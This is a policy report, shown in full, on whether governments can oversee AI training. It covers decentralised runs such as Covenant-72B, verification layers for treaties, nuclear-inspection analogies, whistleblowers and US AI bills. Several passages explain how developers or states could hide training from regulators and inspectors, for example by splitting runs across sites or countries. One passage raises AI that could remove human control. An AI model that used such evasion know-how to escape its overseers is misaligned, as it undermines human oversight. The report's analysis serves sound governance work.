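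Smaller tests support the estimate. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips split between two datacenters 1,000 km apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site.

Google has also developed DiLoCo further for its own use. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group of chips keep training when another group fails or falls behind. A central program combines the updates that have arrived. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their longest run, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations.

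In that run the team simulated the failures expected among 1.2 million chips if each broke down once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. Eight loosely connected groups of chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. Average scores on text tests were almost identical (69.8 and 69.7), and the loosely connected groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The test used artificial failures and a 5-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. But the method also worked with a mixture of faster and slower chips, so a company could add older hardware in distant buildings to a run.

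None of this makes the individual sites much harder to find. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would average about 435 MW, and Epoch's database of datacenters becomes patchy only below 100 MW. Each site would also need permits from a different local authority. Outside analysts at SemiAnalysis have already identified three Google campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They noted the fibre upgrades and forecast that the four campuses would together form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

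Outsiders can no longer match a site to a training run. They may see 23 datacenters without knowing whether the company is using them for one model or for 23 unrelated jobs. A site's power supply also no longer limits the size of a run, since other sites may have done part of the work. If the sites are in different countries, each government can inspect only its own part. A regulator would need the developer's records, or the cooperation of every country involved, to add the parts together.

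Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt and to link sites mostly for projects above 10 GW.

### Covenant-72B and other runs over the internet

Decentralised projects work with far less hardware. The operation counts in the table come from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
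| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Chips working 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Chips working 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | About 65% of datacenter speed while training |

Unlike INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, which accepted only approved participants, Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The organisers used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed to the model, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

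Each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results in about 70 seconds. The exchange was quick because they sent only the largest changes. Their software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 that had changed most in each block. It used 12 bits to record the position of each change and 2 bits for its rough size:

compression = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

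A full update shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The software saved the changes it left out and added them to later rounds.

An open run also has to deal with participants who cheat, for example by copying someone else's update to collect the reward. A checking program tested whether each update improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, because an update actually trained on the assigned text should help more there. On average about 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the program accepted 17.

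The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own datacenters on almost twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The comparison makes decentralised training look better than it is, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data has improved a great deal since then. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, judged that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024. Consilience, the previous attempt at a fairly large scale, had scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than random guessing on questions with four possible answers.

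Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but barely began its training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz, who leads the project, describes a two-day demonstration in which 48 A100 chips each held part of the model, so no participant needed enough memory for all of it. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, the network would have needed almost four years to process Covenant-72B's training text. All 48 chips were in American datacenters, so the result shows only that the technique works under good conditions.

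Other projects aim to use smaller machines. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that gives each section of a model its own training goal, so that a machine can train one section without waiting for the rest. A small model trained this way predicted text nearly as well as one trained normally. In simulations of slow connections, however, quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived on time.

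The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, may be easier to spread out because many machines can generate answers separately while a smaller group updates the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. Later tests cast doubt on whether that model was any better than the one it started from, and the company trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

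### How far such runs could grow

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, around a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. Even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 20 times what the Covenant run used.

Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, while the largest runs overall grew fivefold. If those rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031. But growth from a tiny base is easy to overestimate. Starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026, the trend implies a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations by December, and no project is known to have come close.

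The same network has instead produced smaller models or short demonstrations. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that one group trained a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-linked machines, but does not say how long the training lasted. The team behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor in April 2026. According to BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), its successors planned a model with a trillion parameters. By the autumn, they had published a 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. Participants made it by competing to improve the best version so far, with each winning version becoming the next starting point.

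Epoch AI thinks the supply of willing participants will limit growth more than connection speed will. It guesses at the ceiling from two older projects. Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on volunteers' computers. At that rate, 100 days would yield 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to pass the EU threshold but not California's. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

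The two figures differ by a factor of 150, mainly because volunteers donate spare computers while Bitcoin pays its participants. Bitcoin machines can't train AI, and Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly into training speed, because training makes different demands on hardware. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs probably won't catch up with the largest training runs this decade.

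### Finished abilities on cheap machines

Abilities developed in an enormous datacenter that satellite analysts know about can later become available on a desktop computer, because people can download a model without helping to train it. Open-weight models follow leading closed ones within a few months on common tests, but the best of them are too big for an ordinary computer. Even at half a byte per parameter, one with 2.78 trillion parameters would need 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold a compressed model of about 32 billion parameters, almost 90 times smaller. Abilities therefore take longer to reach consumer hardware, because small models must first catch up with large ones.

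Small models can catch up with larger ones quickly. In Hooker's example, a small Llama model overtook one more than twenty times its size within seven months. If small models always improved that fast, they would make up a 90-fold difference in about ten months, and an ability that first appeared in a leading model would be available on a gaming card roughly a year later. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from one pair of models, and the larger one was not the best of its time. The delay also depends on the task, and in science even large open models may need much longer to catch up.

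A model that fits on a card runs fast enough for one person. The card has to read nearly all the weights for each token, so a card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can generate about 60 tokens a second from a 16-gigabyte model, which is faster than most people read. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful model for many users, or as thousands of agents at once, still takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters, that most people can't afford. A government that could no longer control who has a model might still notice large-scale use of it.

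A compute threshold applies when the developer trains the model, perhaps a year before a gaming card can run a model with the same abilities. Regulators could use that year to test the model and prepare defences, such as fixing the software flaws it can find.

### Chips, purchases and staff

A scattered training run is hard to see from above, but it still needs equipment, money and people. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, datacenter chips that appear in Nvidia's sales figures and fall under US export controls. Location checks on such chips would work the same way in a small building as in a large one, but they would not cover gaming cards, which millions of people own. Kryś and colleagues call for an estimate of the combined computing power consumer cards could supply.

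Electricity records would show much less. At the efficiency of the newest datacenters, eight B200s draw about 16 kilowatts, so 24 participants would have drawn less than 400 kilowatts in total. The EU's reporting rule for datacenters starts at 500 kilowatts, so it would not have covered Covenant-72B even if all the chips had been in one room.

Billing records are more informative. Cruz puts the rental price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour. With 17 accepted updates a round, Covenant-72B needed roughly 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or about 80 days. Renting the participants' machines for that long would have cost over $2 million, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost around 20 times as much. Cloud companies would have records of these payments, although Ansari notes that billing records don't cover chips that people own and keep on their own premises.

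The people involved are easier to identify. Few engineers have made training over the internet work at this scale, and they have mostly published their methods. When the Covenant team left Bittensor, the software and the participants remained, but the next finished model had a seventh as many parameters. One case can't prove that the departure caused this, and the successors may have chosen a smaller model to test their competition.

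Open projects also need publicity. The Covenant organisers announced the run to attract strangers who owned expensive chips, and anyone could count the participants on the blockchain. A private group that trusted its members would not need to advertise, but it would have to find all the hardware itself.

### A lasting loss of sight or a costlier search

Kryś and colleagues give reasons to fear a lasting loss of state control. If participants could coordinate a run directly with one another, no company could stop it, and officials would have no obvious person to hold responsible. Laws based on compute thresholds assume there is a developer who can notify regulators and pay fines. Covenant AI would have filled that role for Covenant-72B, but a leaderless network has nobody to do so. Low-communication training also makes it easier for one developer to split a run between suppliers so that none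 of them sees its full size. Training spread over many small sites could exceed existing thresholds without anyone registering it, though at extra cost.

Epoch AI describes the result as a limit on regulation, because governments that enforce a rule through large datacenters can't enforce it against models people can train without them. In 2026 the limit is around 5 × 10²³ operations, and a network the size of Folding@home would raise it to 2 × 10²⁵. Better algorithms and data make the models below the limit more capable each year, even if the networks stop growing.

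Others expect the search to become more expensive but still possible. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears of lost oversight overstated, because about a dozen companies own the datacenters that matter. Officials can question those companies however many buildings each one uses. Kryś and colleagues themselves expect these companies to keep their lead, since they can adopt any useful technique from the decentralised projects and apply it to far more chips. They also expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, because spreading out a run doesn't reduce the computing it needs.

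For the largest models, the evidence so far suggests that distributed training makes the search more expensive but still possible. Training runs over the internet have all used at least several hundred times less compute than those models, and the sites that big companies link together are themselves huge. Distributed training takes away little oversight of models the size of Covenant-72B, because such runs were already too small for the energy registers and the compute thresholds. How serious that is depends on whether a model of that size can do great harm. Models trained mainly on biological data are the most likely to be that dangerous at this size, and Covenant-72B used more operations than the special threshold the revoked US executive order set for such models.

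### Who gains from decentralisation

Supporters of decentralised training see its resistance to control as a benefit. Toth and Oprisa want people to be able to train models without depending on the few companies that own the largest clusters. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to those companies. A government that can easily monitor and restrict AI could also abuse that ability, and spreading computers among many owners would make such abuse harder.

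The experiments only partly support these hopes. Anyone may download Covenant-72B and build on it, but Cruz writes that almost no one could afford the $50 an hour it cost to help train it. The organisers also chose the model's design and data. Distributed training may even concentrate power further, because it lets the biggest companies get around electricity shortages and train still larger models.

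Openness doesn't require decentralisation either. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, has been training a model with 535 billion parameters in public since August 2026, with its code, data recipe and failed experiments online. The run uses 11 racks of Nvidia hardware and will take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is more than five times as many as Covenant-72B took. Outsiders can follow this run more closely than any company's. But the project depends on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). A network of paying or volunteering participants needs no single donor.

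Decentralised training could have a clearer advantage with private data. Hospitals, carmakers or households might let a model learn from records they would never give an AI company, because the records could stay on their own computers. Kryś and colleagues think this could also help countries cooperate without sending data across borders. It would keep the data from governments as well as companies, so a regulator who wanted to know what a model had learned from would have to ask every participant.

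## Oversight that combines several signals, and what it costs

Chip sales records show how much computing a company or country could do. Satellite images and power bills show where the computing happens and on what scale. To learn what the computers are doing, a government needs insiders, inspectors or instruments attached to the machines.

You can't tell from a power bill, for example, whether a datacenter is forecasting the weather or training a language model. Ansari notes that training causes long periods of high, steady power use. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and financial modelling can produce a similar pattern, and no published study measures how often a detector that relied on power alone would mistake them for AI training.

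An insider such as an engineer may know exactly what one cluster is doing but never hear about another one abroad. A government could combine insiders' reports with other sources so that each covers gaps in the others. No government has yet run such a system, so the evidence comes from proposals and older kinds of inspection.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from a method used by nuclear inspectors. A country or company first declares its large-scale AI work, meaning anything that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors then check four claims:

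1. The declared computations really produced the declared models and outputs.
2. The models, data and code meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test.
3. The known datacenters did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden datacenters or large scattered collections of chips.

If all four claims are true, nobody has used large-scale compute to break the rules. A cheater would look for the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden datacenters, the cheater would build a hidden datacenter, and the system would have only a 30 percent chance of catching it. Adding a second, independent method that finds half of hidden datacenters would raise that chance to 65 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.5).

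Baker and colleagues therefore want several layers of checks, each of which could in principle test all four claims.

| Layer | What it would detect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Computations that don't match the declared code, data and model | The chips have no back doors, and owners replace chips that lack the features |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data exchanges that don't fit the declared work | Both sides trust the taps, and the chips have no other way to communicate |
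| Power meters and other sensors | More computation than the developer declared | Inspectors can convert the readings into operations and repeat some of the work on a trusted computer |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Someone who knows is willing and able to report it |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Accomplices can't all lie convincingly |
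| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret purchases and private messages | Spies can get the information, and other countries believe it |

The sensor layer resembles an audit. The developer declares what it computed, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts to check the results. They also compare the total number of declared operations with a rough estimate based on the power readings. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If that estimate could be off by 10 percent, the developer could hide 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

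Features inside the chip could leave a smaller margin of error, but they are further from use. One design that Ansari describes would scatter 10,000 security circuits across a chip, taking up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Each circuit would use up a licence as the chip works. Another design would seal the chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari thinks such devices should meet the standard of nuclear seals, which show that someone has tampered with them but can't stop a determined state from doing so.

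The layers may be less independent than they appear. A government that threatens its engineers' families weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and one that secretly alters the inspectors' devices could defeat both the taps and the sensors. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

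### A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, potentially for decades, though people could keep using existing AI models.

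| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, which only triggers extra duties. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Covenant-72B, which strangers trained over the internet, would have needed approval.

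Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so one unmonitored group of chips could do little alone. But 64 such groups linked over the internet could reach 10²⁴ in four weeks, or somewhat longer with slow connections. The limit would also affect very small users. A university department that owned one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about 20 H100-equivalents, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

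The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, power monitoring, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Since better algorithms could make models more capable without more compute, the treaty would also ban some research and have officials interview researchers to enforce the ban.

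The plan assumes that the US and China both fear superintelligence more than they fear losing to each other. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful technology and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets. They thought the plan was technically feasible in November 2025, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations can produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier.

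### How nuclear inspectors count

Both proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep an account for each part of a plant:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should end with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the missing 3 kg could be a theft or a measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error there would be about 80 kg, or roughly ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and wipe surfaces to collect particles that could reveal undeclared work.

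The accounts cover only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

An inspector can count chips more accurately than plutonium, because each chip is a separate object and can carry a serial number. But a count doesn't show how the chips are used, and a chip can stay in its rack all year while doing forbidden work for a month. A sample of uranium gives some evidence of its purpose, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent and bombs typically need about 90 percent. An H100 chip, by contrast, can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model, and neither use leaves radioactive dust that inspectors could sample.

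Chips are in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, whereas many countries mine uranium. Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If inspectors could track all new chips, the ones they had missed would gradually matter less, although better algorithms would let those older chips do more.

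### The end of New START inspections

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. A few visits were enough because the host didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose.

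The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired three years later without another inspection.

An AI treaty would depend on consent in the same way, and losing the inspectors would do more damage. American satellites could still watch Russian missile silos after the visits stopped. If China or the United States expelled AI inspectors, satellites would show that the datacenters were still there, but not whether a banned model was being trained inside them.

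### Whistleblowers

A state may find it easier to deceive visiting inspectors than to keep all its own engineers quiet. The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know, as it does for large firms that hide wages from the tax office. If each of 100 staff on a secret training project independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. If careful vetting and the threat of prison cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the combined chance falls to about 10 percent. Baker and colleagues likewise think that how well a whistleblower programme works would depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

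Whistleblowers can face severe personal risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of the plant to the *Sunday Times*. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, seized him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public reporting channels and ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

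Insiders have already influenced the American debate. In September 2026, a group of advocacy organisations cited several whistleblower accounts in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The organisations argued that companies decide how much to disclose when openness is voluntary, and asked Congress to require independent audits.

### Government evaluators inside companies

A government can send inspectors within its own borders without a rival's permission. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives are drafting, would have the US government do this. Its outline appeared on 19 November 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December.

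*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over releases | Commerce Secretary may block unacceptably dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval | Government may block dangerous models |
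| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Licensing rules | No |
| Main sponsors | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with hidden use, because its evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally as well as before it released them. A company can use a powerful model for its own research for months while outsiders see only older products. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. On-site evaluators could check such limits much better than officials who received a yearly report. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they also wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

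Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, before the MONITOR Act appeared, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Republican sponsor of that version is not formally a sponsor of the revised one.

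The SAFE AI Act's timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. The White House is moving faster on a narrower measure and has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

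Even evaluators who work inside a company can miss problems. Dozens of federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost over $6 billion. Inspectors who spend years with the same staff may also come to see problems the way the staff do, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country, normally limits each posting to seven years. Someone evaluating an AI company would also need to understand its newest methods, which few people outside the leading companies do.

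### Scott's forest

The case against more legibility often begins with an example from *Seeing Like a State*. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, their forests would yield each year. Foresters calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained and sent out teams to count the trees of each size. Their successors then changed the forests to suit the calculations. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce.

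The first planting grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had left rich soil. But spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the damage became clear only with the second planting, about a century after the programme began. Scott cites a forester's estimate that timber production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Storms and pests also did more harm when all the trees were alike, and villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that had never appeared in the accounts. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and bred ants to replace some of the wildlife.

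A rule about FLOP could have similar effects. Developers facing a limit would put more effort into better data and reinforcement learning, so models could become more capable while the totals officials track stayed steady. The treaty would go further by rearranging the industry to make it easier to inspect, as the foresters did with their trees. It would collect chips in a limited number of monitored places and extend controls to research.

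Supporters of measuring compute can reply that counting trees did no harm until foresters replanted the forest to match the count. Similarly, a developer that only has to report its compute has little reason to train models differently. Regulators can also combine FLOP counts with open-ended tests for dangers that nobody has listed, which is one argument for having evaluators on site. This is a good defence of reporting rules but a weaker one of strict limits, which work by changing what developers do. The treaty's drafters would accept much of the damage from such limits because they want AI development to slow down, but a university department with one server would bear some of it too.

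### Privacy and trade secrets

Inspectors who can see everything a datacenter does could also see users' conversations, a company's unpublished methods and its weights. A rival state might send spies as inspectors. Baker and colleagues answer that a sealed computer that both sides have examined could check the records and report only whether they match the declaration. New START applied the same principle by letting warheads stay covered during inspections. But nobody has yet built such a system for AI to the standard rival states would need, and a device with access to several companies' secrets would attract thieves.

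They would also limit checks to work on thousands of chips, which leaves out personal computers and small laboratories. That protects most people's privacy, but the checks would miss a dangerous model that runs on a few chips. Interviews are harder to limit. Better lie detectors could make interviews more useful, but governments could then use the same technology on dissidents.

Inspection can sometimes replace a harsher rule. The United States restricts chip sales to whole countries partly because it can't see how buyers use the chips. If exporters could prove that a hospital was using its chips only to analyse scans, a government might allow such sales.

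### Abuse by the state

A government that can inspect and stop AI models might favour companies that support it, or keep the best models for its own police and army, even if it isn't a dictatorship. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, supposedly an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An evaluator inside a company would be in a difficult position if the president's staff wanted a particular answer, though the report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result.

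*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophes from AI.

Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, such as switching off chips remotely. Courts could review orders, and legislators could require the government to publish its reasons. The treaty's drafters admit that it creates some risks of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is more dangerous because advanced AI could itself concentrate power. That judgment depends on how likely one thinks such AI is. Legal safeguards are more convincing where courts already overrule governments, but a treaty would have to include countries where they rarely do.

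### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should mainly make societies better at withstanding harm. They think attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading are hard to enforce and concentrate it in a few hands, which makes any failure worse. On this view, a government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks should help hospitals and power companies fix their software, and one worried about engineered diseases should improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI, and against models that no inspector has found.

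Supporters of restrictions reply that resilience works best when people can learn from smaller failures. A society may adapt to fraud or hacking, but it could not learn from an event that killed most people or permanently removed human control. Defences also take time to build, and rules that delay the release of a dangerous model could provide some of that time. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how likely the worst cases are and how much warning there would be.

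Resilience also requires governments and companies to collect information. A firm that screens DNA orders has to know who its customers are and what they want to make. Hospitals that share details of a cyberattack may have to let outsiders examine their systems.
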